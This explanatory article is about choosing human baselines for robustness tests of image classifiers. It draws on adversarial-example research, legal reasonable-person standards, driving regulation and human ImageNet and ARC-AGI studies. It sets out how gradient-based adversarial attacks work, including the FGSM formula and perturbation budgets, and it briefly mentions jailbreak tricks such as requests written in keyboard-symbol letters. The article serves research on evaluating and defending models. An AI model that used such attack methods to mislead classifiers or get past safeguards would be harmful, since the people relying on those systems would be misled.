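# Choosing human baselines for judging model errors in robustness tests

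## Why robustness tests need a human reference

A robustness test measures whether a machine-learning model still answers correctly after someone has altered its input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. The alteration may be noise, blur, or a pattern calculated to mislead the model. People would make some of the resulting errors too, because the picture has become hard to read, but hardly anyone would make the others. To tell these errors apart, a tester needs a human baseline, meaning people's measured answers on the same inputs.

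The question goes back to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a barely visible change to each one. AlexNet then labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples and found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so one badly trained model could not explain the errors.

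They also compared calculated changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right under noise heavy enough to leave the digits "hardly readable". Calculated changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave what became the standard example. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and after an imperceptible change it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Both papers largely left readers to confirm by eye that people would give the same label before and after the change.

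### How an attack works

To train a network, a program repeatedly compares the network's answer with the label, expresses the mismatch as a number (the loss), and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains that an attack uses gradients to adjust the input instead of the network. The weights stay fixed, and the attack changes the pixels in whichever direction increases the loss.

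Szegedy and colleagues set this up as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The sign of the gradient determines whether each brightness value in the image moves up or down, and ε sets how far every value moves. In the panda example, ε matched the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

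Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a model sums its inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If an attacker changes each of the n inputs by ε, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so changes too small to see individually can produce a large shift. Random noise mostly lacks this effect because some of its changes raise the total and others lower it, so they cancel. Deep networks are more complicated than a sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

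The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image. A common budget for small images is 8/255 of the brightness range, which lets each pixel value move by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual multi-step attack under that budget, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the model's loss, then moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it. Other budgets cap the number of pixels that can change, or the overall distance between the original and altered images.

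Adversarial training runs such attacks while the network is learning and teaches it to give the altered images their original labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) says this helps "in a narrowly defined sense". The network's answers become more stable within the budget, but they need not match people's answers anywhere else.

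The budget, ε, stands in for a person's judgment. According to Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, it is meant to ensure that the change doesn't alter the input's meaning. Papernot and colleagues similarly describe the attacker's aim as finding inputs that people classify correctly and the network does not. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, notes that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with a rule that copies the label from a nearby image. So although the attack is defined by reference to people, its measurement doesn't involve them. Relying on the budget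 means assuming that small changes never mislead people and that every image within the budget keeps its label, but both are empirical questions.

### Corruptions and attacks

A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or frost, that isn't aimed at a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test set ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The paper measures corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy across such conditions. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker can find.

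Corrupted images are the same for every model, so one set of human answers can serve many comparisons. But an attacker tailors images to the model under test, so people have to see the images that this attack produced against that model, and their answers to images from earlier attacks are of limited use.

Corruptions also have no fixed limit to keep them mild. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To make scores comparable across corruptions, they divide each model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption, and they remark that any baseline would do. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it cannot show whether a person could still recognise anything in the thickest fog.

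### The label, people's answers and people's opinions

To score a robustness test, the tester has to compare the model's answer with a reference. One option is the original label, the class assigned to the image before it was altered. Another is human performance, measured by showing participants the altered image and asking them to name the object themselves. A third is human judgment of the model's answer, where participants see the image together with the model's label and decide whether that label is acceptable.

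These measurements can give different results for the same image. If a photograph of a husky is blurred until most participants call it a wolf, a model that answers "wolf" agrees with them, but both are wrong by the original label, "husky". If the model instead answers "German shepherd", few participants may have given that answer, yet many might accept it as understandable once they see it. Readers learn very little from a report that "humans agree with the model" unless the tester says which measurement produced the agreement.

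Theorists ran into a related tangle. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. They differ in what the model's new answer has to contradict:

- the model's own answer to the unaltered input,
- the original label,
- the true label of the altered input.

The definitions coincide if the model was right about the original input and the alteration left the true class unchanged. Neither condition always holds. Diochnos and colleagues prefer to judge predictions against the true label of the altered input, because only a prediction that contradicts that label is certain to be a mistake. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls this definition "typically not measurable", since testers usually have no labels for altered inputs. Human baselines can supply labels,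 but those labels will include the participants' own mistakes.

### Four possible results

Let "right" mean that an answer matches the original label. Comparing people and model on one altered input then gives four possible results.

| People | Model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error to explain |
| Right | Wrong | A defect in the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unclear: the input may have become unreadable, or people and model may have failed for different reasons |
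| Wrong | Right | Unclear: the model may pick up something people miss, or may ignore a change that people rightly notice |

When people are right and the model is wrong, the reading is fairly direct. Somebody found the correct answer in the very same input, so the information was still there and the original label still fits. What failed was the model. (A lucky guess by one participant would not carry this weight, of course; the argument needs answers that are reliable.)

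If people and the model are both wrong, we can't infer that the image still held enough information to identify the object. Heavy noise may have removed that information, in which case no observer could have done better. Or the participants may have seen the image too briefly, which would not explain the model's error. Even when the information is lost, not every answer is reasonable. If people mistake a blurred husky for a wolf and a model calls it a teapot, they have made different kinds of error.

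In the remaining combination, the model's answer matches the original label and people's answers don't. An ordinary benchmark counts this as a success for the model, and sometimes it may be one. The noisy digits of 2013 were hardly readable, yet a network classified half of them correctly, apparently by using traces that the eye misses. In other cases the match is not a real success. Tramèr and colleagues describe an alteration that turns a 3 into something people read as a 5, while the model still answers "3" and is scored as correct.

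Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, build the human reference into the definition itself. They start from a reference classifier, which for vision tasks is the human visual system. A change within the budget counts as adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the model agreed with the reference on the unaltered input,
- the reference gives the same answer before and after the change,
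- the model disagrees with the reference afterwards.

### Errors the model already made

Requiring the model to agree with people before the image is altered excludes errors that the alteration did not cause. If the model already disagrees with people on the clean image, Suggala and colleagues treat the disagreement as an ordinary classification error, which may well be a defect but is not evidence about robustness.

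A large share of a model's errors under attack can be errors it makes without any attack. Reznik and colleagues report accuracies for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. The most accurate, Swin-L, gets 79.7% right on unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Its error rate under attack is therefore 37.7%, but it is wrong on 20.3% of the images without any attack. Because the budget allows an image to be left unchanged, those images also count as failures under attack. The attack added only the other 17.4 percentage points. For ResNet-101, the weakest of the four, it added 28.8 points to a clean error rate of 29.0%.

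Hendrycks and Dietterich make a similar correction for corruptions. One of their scores subtracts a model's error rate on clean images from its error rate on corrupted ones. This difference doesn't show how many errors the corruption caused, because a corruption can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which partly offsets the new errors. To sort the errors, the tester has to compare the model's answers on the clean and corrupted versions of each image.

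Stable predictions are not enough to show robustness either. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), which derives reliability requirements for machine vision from human performance, distinguishes keeping answers correct from keeping predictions unchanged over the range of image alterations that do not affect people. Checking for unchanged predictions requires no labels for the test images, but a model that classifies a panda as a gibbon both before and after the alteration passes that check.

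People also make mistakes on clean images. If a participant cannot tell two breeds of dog apart in a sharp photograph, blur is not the reason they confuse them in a blurred one. A complete record for one image therefore includes the label, the model's answers before and after the alteration, and people's answers before and after it.

### What the tester has to decide

Collecting such a record involves several choices, and most of them can change which errors count as defects. The first is whether the model must match a typical person, match an expert, or do better than either, which depends on what the system is for. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the European Union's AI Act, similarly argues that which input changes are critical depends on the intended use, and that "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague a goal.

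Next the tester picks the participants and a rule for combining their answers when they disagree. The viewing time for each image, the answer choices and the instructions all affect how well participants do, so the tester has to fix these before anyone compares scores. The tester then checks that the altered inputs still fit their original labels, since an error on an input that no longer fits its label proves little. With the valid inputs, the tester can measure how much change people tolerate before their own answers become less accurate.

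It makes sense to judge the model's errors only after that, first by comparing each one with people's answers and then by checking whether the model fails on the same inputs as people do. Text needs separate treatment because changing one word can change the meaning of a sentence, while a faint change to a pixel rarely changes what a picture shows. Finally, the tester has to decide how widely the result applies, since a baseline from one group of people, on one task, under one set of conditions, may not settle what the model should do elsewhere.

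## Deciding which human standard an error must meet

A model's error is reasonable if the human standard that the tester applies allows it, and a defect otherwise. At least five standards are in use, and the same error can be reasonable under one and a defect under another.

Human standards for judging an error can diverge widely. Suppose snow partly covers a speed-limit sign that reads 30, and a model reads it as 80. Of 100 drivers who look at the same photograph, sixty read 30, thirty-five read 80, and five can't tell. When they see the sign without snow, ninety-nine read it correctly.

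### What each standard excuses

The most familiar standard is the average person's performance, usually measured as accuracy over a whole set of photographs. If drivers read 60% of snowy signs correctly, a model that also reads 60% correctly meets the standard. Its errors can be of any kind, however odd, as long as it makes no more of them than people do.

Another standard holds that if a change does not affect people, it should not affect the model. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* turns this idea into formal requirements. The snow does affect people, so under this standard the misreading is not a defect. The same misreading would be a defect if it were caused by a faint pattern that no driver notices.

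The competent professional is a different kind of standard, taken from the law of negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which examines legal liability for AI agents, describes the English *Bolam* test. Professionals are not negligent under this test if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper and that stands up to "logical scrutiny". To apply the test to the sign, we would ask whether driving instructors would defend reading it as 80. The body of opinion need not be a majority, so this standard can excuse an answer that most experts would not give.

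In law, a reasonable person is someone who takes due care. A driver who can't tell whether a sign reads 30 or 80 has good reason to treat it as 30. Under this standard, the model's mistake isn't excused just because the thirty-five drivers made it too.

The last candidate standard is what users accept. Many people would probably find the model's misreading understandable, because a 3 partly hidden by snow looks like an 8.

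An ordinary experiment can measure average accuracy, the effect of a change on people, or users' acceptance. The professional standard requires access to experts. The reasonable person standard also requires someone to decide what due care involves, which can't be determined by counting answers.

### The argument for the reasonable person

Rane (2024), in *Position*, argues that machine-learning researchers should make meeting the legal standard an explicit goal for AI systems. AI systems increasingly do work that people used to do, and society already has a way of judging people who do that work. American courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done under similar circumstances.

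She distinguishes intelligence from reasonableness, since a person can have one without the other, and thinks AI research mostly measures intelligence. An accuracy score counts mistakes but does not record whether other people could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Two models with the same score could therefore cause very different amounts of trouble.

Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person. Average drivers occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable driver would not take that risk. This is a problem for human baselines because experiments measure what people do. If thirty-five drivers misread the snowy sign because they barely looked, their answers show that the mistake is common, but not that it is excusable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether AI models track people's legal judgments, makes a similar point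 about a grocery store cleaning up a spill. A court may look at how other stores behave, but deciding what care is reasonable is a normative judgment and "not simply a matter of counting".

*Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) shows how the standard works. A man built a haystack beside his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. When it did and burned down the neighbour's property, he argued that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen it. The court ordered him to pay. Rane concludes that a reputation for erratic behaviour does not excuse an AI system or the people responsible for it.

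In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline that way. The same reasoning applies fairly well to adversarial examples, because developers have known since 2013 that some patterns of pixels will fool a classifier, even though they can't predict which ones.

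Rane also explains why the law often prefers standards to rules. A rule, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, applies whatever the circumstances, while a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast in bad weather, depends on them. A perturbation budget is a rule in this sense. The reasonable person standard can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but it is much harder to measure. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the decision, calling the concept of reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative".

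Rane accepts that limit. She asks for close qualitative study of how models behave, using data from both people and models, and she leaves open whether an interpretation can be reasonable if only one person in 100 shares it. A tester with thousands of errors to sort has to decide, and the practical solution is to set a cut-off before seeing the results and state that it is the tester's own choice.

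It is also unclear who should judge. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal on liability for AI agents, objects that most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to evaluate whether an AI's output is reasonable. It proposes that courts instead check whether the developer built in specific safeguards for interaction with users. The objection is weaker for image labels, since anyone can see that "teapot" is a strange answer to a picture of a dog. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) has a language model classify answers as reasonable, neutral or unreasonable, using a description of the reasonable person. This takes little effort, but it produces no human answers and so can't serve as a human baseline.

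### A standard in force: the competent and careful driver

Automated driving shows what happens when a human standard becomes law. In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission set out three options, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault,
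- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to prepare safety principles that aim for safer roads overall and a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers.

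The Department argues that this standard is above average, because average drivers include people who are distracted or drunk, and people who can drive well but don't always take care. Rane makes the same distinction between average and reasonable drivers. In six workshops that the Department commissioned, participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average. In an earlier government consultation, though, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it.

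UN Regulation 157, available on the legal research site Lexploria, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It sets specific requirements for some situations, such as staying at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. Where it sets none, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

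An annex to the regulation describes two computer models that estimate whether this driver could have prevented a given crash. Both models either do nothing or brake fully, so they leave out the anticipation that makes a driver careful. When researchers later ran them through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in, the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later than the humans had. A standard can therefore refer to a human driver but rely on a formula that doesn't match human driving very well.

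The newer global rules also require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected them to enter into force about a month later, but the British consultation published that month gave early 2027. Some countries, including Canada, must write them into domestic regulation before they can enforce them.

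Britain's principles are still in draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome.

The Department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce statistically significant results and because collision figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. The draft instead sets out ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and driving predictably. Under the tenth, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who follow traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the human driver more specifically, as someone skilled enough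 to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The Department also mentions an unnamed operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted. Waymo's reference model, NIEON, similarly represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the potential conflict. The closest equivalent in an image experiment would be to use only the answers of participants who were alert and paying attention. This sets a higher standard than using every participant's answers, so the tester has to report the restriction.

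### How users react to errors that look unreasonable

Users may reject a system for errors that a regulator would tolerate. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same tasks to be hard for AI as for humans. Someone with this expectation will take a failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the system is generally bad.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. The model solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, but its failures were almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems.

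Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They lowered their expectations more after learning that it had failed an easy problem than after learning that it had failed a hard one. The model is long out of date, but the finding is about what people believe, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't present the model's scores as a measure of newer systems.

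Dreyfuss and Raux tested reactions to unreasonable errors in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers selected five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents rated both of Dewey's answers as about equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable. Parents judged reasonableness by rating how likely it was that "a reasonable human would misunderstand the questions in the way the AI did". For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more reasonable failure than advice on baby food.

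The main experiment had 905 participants, all of whom were parents, expecting a child, or trying for one. Each saw three useful answers followed by two failures. One group saw more reasonable failures than the other.

| Outcome | More reasonable failures | Less reasonable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in expected accuracy | Smaller | 80% larger |
| Drop in trust | Smaller | 75% larger |
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
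| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The last row represents only about 15 people against 6, so it is much weaker evidence than the other three. Still, the results consistently show that users react to the kind of error even when the answers are equally useless.

These reactions were a poor guide to the chatbot's quality, since users rated most of its answers as very useful. Misplaced expectations can also lead people to rely on AI too much. In another experiment, participants could assign easy and hard maths problems to either humans or an AI. Humans did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best choice was to split the work. But 34% of participants gave both sets to the AI when the researchers presented it as a character called Morgan, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. This sample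 had only 117 people, but an earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-reliance on the black box.

A test based on users' acceptance can therefore help predict whether people will keep using a system, but it doesn't establish whether they should.

### Why unfamiliar errors are harder to catch

An error can be more dangerous because it is unfamiliar, even when users don't mind it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that society has spent centuries developing checks for human error. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none are left inside the patient.

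Such checks work because human errors are fairly predictable. People tend to go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, and one mistake in calculus suggests that more will follow. Tiredness makes errors more likely, and people who are out of their depth often say so. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models spread their errors more evenly across topics and state them as confidently as correct answers. A supervisor who checks only the difficult cases will miss many of these errors. ChatGPT's maths results fit Schneier and Sanders's description, because it failed easy and hard problems at about the same rate.

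In their essay, Schneier and Sanders don't measure how many errors slip past human checks. They do note that some apparently strange model behaviour is quite human. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Some tricks that get models to break their rules resemble those con artists use on people, while others, such as writing a dangerous request in letters drawn from keyboard symbols, wouldn't fool a person. So a tester needs human answers to the same inputs before calling an error unfamiliar.

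### Objections to human standards

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model's strange answer may rest on real evidence that people can't see. They altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, then relabelled each image with that wrong class. The new labels looked like mistakes to a person. Yet a new network trained on these images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that are actually associated with each class. On this view, the model is working as intended, and judging it by a human standard penalises it for using information that people miss.

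This explains the error, but the answer is still wrong, because a panda is still a panda when an invisible change makes the model call it a "gibbon". And because people can't see the pattern, they can't notice when an attacker has changed it. For Rane, the standard depends on where the system operates. Programs that play Go or predict how proteins fold have succeeded by finding solutions that people would not, and she sees little threat as long as they stay within those uses. Once a system deals with the public, she wants it to meet at least the standard that applies to people in the same situation. The objection is strongest where the truth can be checked without relying on human eyesight. If a biopsy can confirm what a scan shows, the tester should score the model against the biopsy, even where doctors see nothing in the scan.

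Some systems already outperform people, but a human standard can still serve as a minimum for them. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, though it cautions that the figures come from one operator in the United States. The British Act allows for a higher standard with the words "equivalent to or higher than", but the Department found no agreed definition of one, and industry respondents said that nobody could measure it.

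In 2025, the legal scholar Diamantis proposed a standard that can rise over time. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems doing the task. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI systems cause 1. If people drive 90% of the miles, the average is 3.7, and a new system that causes 2 injuries per million miles passes. Once AI systems drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.3 and the same system fails.

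This works for total harm, but it doesn't account for the kind of error. A system could pass while making mistakes that no person would make, as long as they were rare. Better average performance can also hide failures on easy cases, as the maths experiment showed. Human answers remain useful for finding those failures even when the model outperforms people overall.

A more basic worry is that excusing an error does not prevent the harm it causes. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, according to the Department. The reasonable person standard partly addresses this problem, since it doesn't excuse carelessness just because it is common. But careful people make mistakes too, so the tester can record defects and hazards separately. If careful drivers also misread a sign, the model's error may be reasonable, but the sign is still a hazard that somebody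 has to deal with. Rane likewise treats human reasonableness as only a lower bound for police algorithms, and would ideally add many further restrictions.

A model's errors differ from a person's because every copy of the model can repeat them. Suppose a certain kind of glare misleads one driver in 100. If 10,000 drivers meet it, about 100 go wrong. If 10,000 cars running the same model meet it, nearly all or nearly none may go wrong. An attacker who finds a change that causes an error can use it on the whole fleet. Manufacturers can also send a correction to every car, which has no equivalent among human drivers. Until they do, the error stays, because the new UN rules do not let a driving system rely on learning that modifies it on the road. A human baseline can therefore help show whether one error is reasonable, but the tester must estimate separately how many copies would repeat it.

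Finally, there may be no single human answer to use as the standard. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, had 240 people rate the possible answers to 300 items from ten AI benchmarks. On average, 63.51% of participants agreed with the official label, and for 26.67% of the items fewer than half did. Many of the items concerned social situations or humour, so the figures probably overstate how much people disagree about what a photograph shows.

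Standards also vary with place and time. Rane gives the example of software that looks for poachers in drone footage of African national parks. Developers in the United States may not consider that a farmer near a park often has to shoot predators that attack his livestock. She also points out that a century or two ago, people would have called it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. A tester should therefore state whose standard the test uses and when the answers were collected.

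### Matching the standard to the purpose

A test can serve several purposes, and the tester may then need to sort the same errors more than once.

| Purpose | Human standard | When an error is a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety approval | The competent professional, or the reasonable person where no profession sets a bar | A qualified person taking due care would have avoided it. Dangerous errors that people share stay on the list of hazards. |
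| Science of vision | The average person's performance, including typical mistakes | People rarely make that error on that input. Correct answers where people fail also count as differences. |
| User trust | What users accept | Users who see the input and the answer find the mistake unreasonable. |
| Security | If the change does not affect people, it should not affect the model | An attacker can cause it without changing people's answers. |

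## Choosing whom to test and how to combine their answers

The choice of participants depends on the standard used to judge the model: members of the profession for a professional standard, users for a test of user trust, and a broad sample of the public for the average person's performance. In practice, testers often use whoever is available, and the best-known human score on ImageNet came from one person.

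Russakovsky and colleagues published that score in 2015. One person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, and that person's accuracy became the widely quoted human baseline (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*). Also in 2015, other researchers announced that a classifier had surpassed people at labelling images. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that this claim relied on a single annotator. A comparison with one person can't show whether the model has beaten people in general or just that person.

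### Four kinds of participants

| Participants | Cost | Attention | Knowledge of the categories | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Low, about $15 an hour in the study by Cowley and colleagues | Uneven, so the test needs checks | Everyday categories only | People who do online tasks for money may differ from the public |
| Trained labellers | Wages for training as well as testing | Good if they get feedback | Learned from examples | They pick up the dataset's own labelling habits |
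| Domain experts | Highest, and few are available | Usually good, but their time is short | Deep in a narrow field | Experts from one institution may share its habits |
| The researchers | No fees, but a lot of staff time | High | Excellent | They know which result they hope for, and may have seen the images |

Knowledge of the categories matters most when the list of answers is long. ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog, and untrained people struggle to tell many of them apart even in sharp photographs. With objects, the problem is that people recognise the thing in the picture but don't realise that the list has a category for it.

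Experts can help without taking the test. Shankar and colleagues asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience to advise them on difficult breeds. Using the judge only as an adviser made sense because a dog judge has no special advantage with other categories, such as stingrays or picket fences.

Cowley and colleagues advise against testing members of the research team, because researchers bring systematic biases about how to do the task. But all five participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were its co-authors, since the team found it hard to persuade anyone else to put in the hours.

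### Five trained people on the full ImageNet task

The five practised on 3,000 photographs, with extra drills on groups such as terriers and monkeys in which they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They also wrote a guide with detailed entries for 431 of the 1,000 categories. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per category. Each person labelled 2,000 photographs. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, but a few took as long as 40 minutes. The whole task took a typical participant 36 hours.

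Half of the photographs came from the original ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a replica that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by closely following the original collection procedure. Participants saw the two halves shuffled together. The photographs were unaltered, so the comparison tests whether accuracy holds up under a small natural change in the data, known as a distribution shift, rather than under noise or an attack.

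Ordinary scoring accepts one label per photograph, but about 18% of the validation images had more than one correct label. One shows a groom and a gown in front of a picket fence, but only "picket fence" counted as correct. Shankar and colleagues therefore used multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that reviewers have judged correct for the image. Three of the five reviewers had already reviewed 182,597 answers from 72 models. After the test, all five also reviewed the human answers so that a correct label no model had proposed would not count as a mistake.

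| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard model | 84.2% | 75.7% |

Each person's accuracy changed by less than one point between the two sets, while FixRes lost about six points and ResNet-50 more than eight. Without the human results, the models' losses might have been put down to harder photographs in the new set, but the new photographs were no harder for people. The losses are a defect if a change that doesn't affect people shouldn't affect a model. Shankar and colleagues concluded that neural networks had made little or no progress on this kind of robustness in a decade, and that even a thousand times more training data had not closed the gap.

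The participants helped decide which labels were correct, which is a weakness. Three of them had seen the test images while reviewing the models' answers, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. Memory can't explain the whole result, because D and E, who had never seen the images, maintained their accuracy just as well. Each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so people may have lost a little accuracy, but a loss of six points would have shown up clearly.

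People and models also mislabeled different kinds of photographs. All five people mislabeled the same ten, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabeled the same 27, 19 of them of objects such as a cup and a nail. On objects alone, person C scored 99.1% on the original set and 99.8% on the replica, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%. A single average would understate human accuracy on objects and overstate it on dogs. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting results for dogs, other animals and objects separately.

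These results are for models from 2020, so they don't show whether today's models still lose accuracy on the replica. To find out, a tester would have to run a current model on both sets with the same multi-label scoring, and check that the photographs weren't in its training data, since both sets have been public for years.

### How the rule for combining answers changes the baseline

On the original set, whether the five people beat FixRes depends on how the tester combines their scores. Their mean is 95.2%, just below the model's 95.5%, but their median is 95.7% and the best person scored 97.3%. On ImageNetV2 the choice makes no difference, because even the lowest-scoring person beat the model.

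The effect is much larger in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test made up of puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When the test launched, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs it, listed human results of 60% for the panel's average and 100% for "at least 2 humans". A model that solved 80% would be 20 percentage points ahead of people or 20 points behind them, depending on which figure is used.

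Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public on a large pool of candidate puzzles and kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. If a puzzle had several parts, each of the two had to solve only one part. The 100% figure therefore follows from how the puzzles were selected, and nobody had to solve every puzzle to produce it.

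The average success rate also depends on which puzzles are included and how attempts are grouped. Chollet and colleagues give figures of 62%, 66% and 75% for different choices. They counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on was recorded as failing it.

| Rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often does someone from this group answer correctly? | A few careless participants pull it down |
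| Median | How well does the middle participant do? | It hides a minority who struggle |
| Best person | How well can a person do this task? | The top score is partly luck if each person sees few images |
| Majority vote | Which answer do most people give to this image? | It treats 51% and 99% agreement alike |
| At least one | Can anybody do this? | It rises with the number of people tested |

ARC Prize has since changed its own rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human reference. That reference used to be the second-best player's result on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, in at least one level, an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. The second-best result therefore partly reflected luck, and ARC Prize replaced it with the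 median player's.

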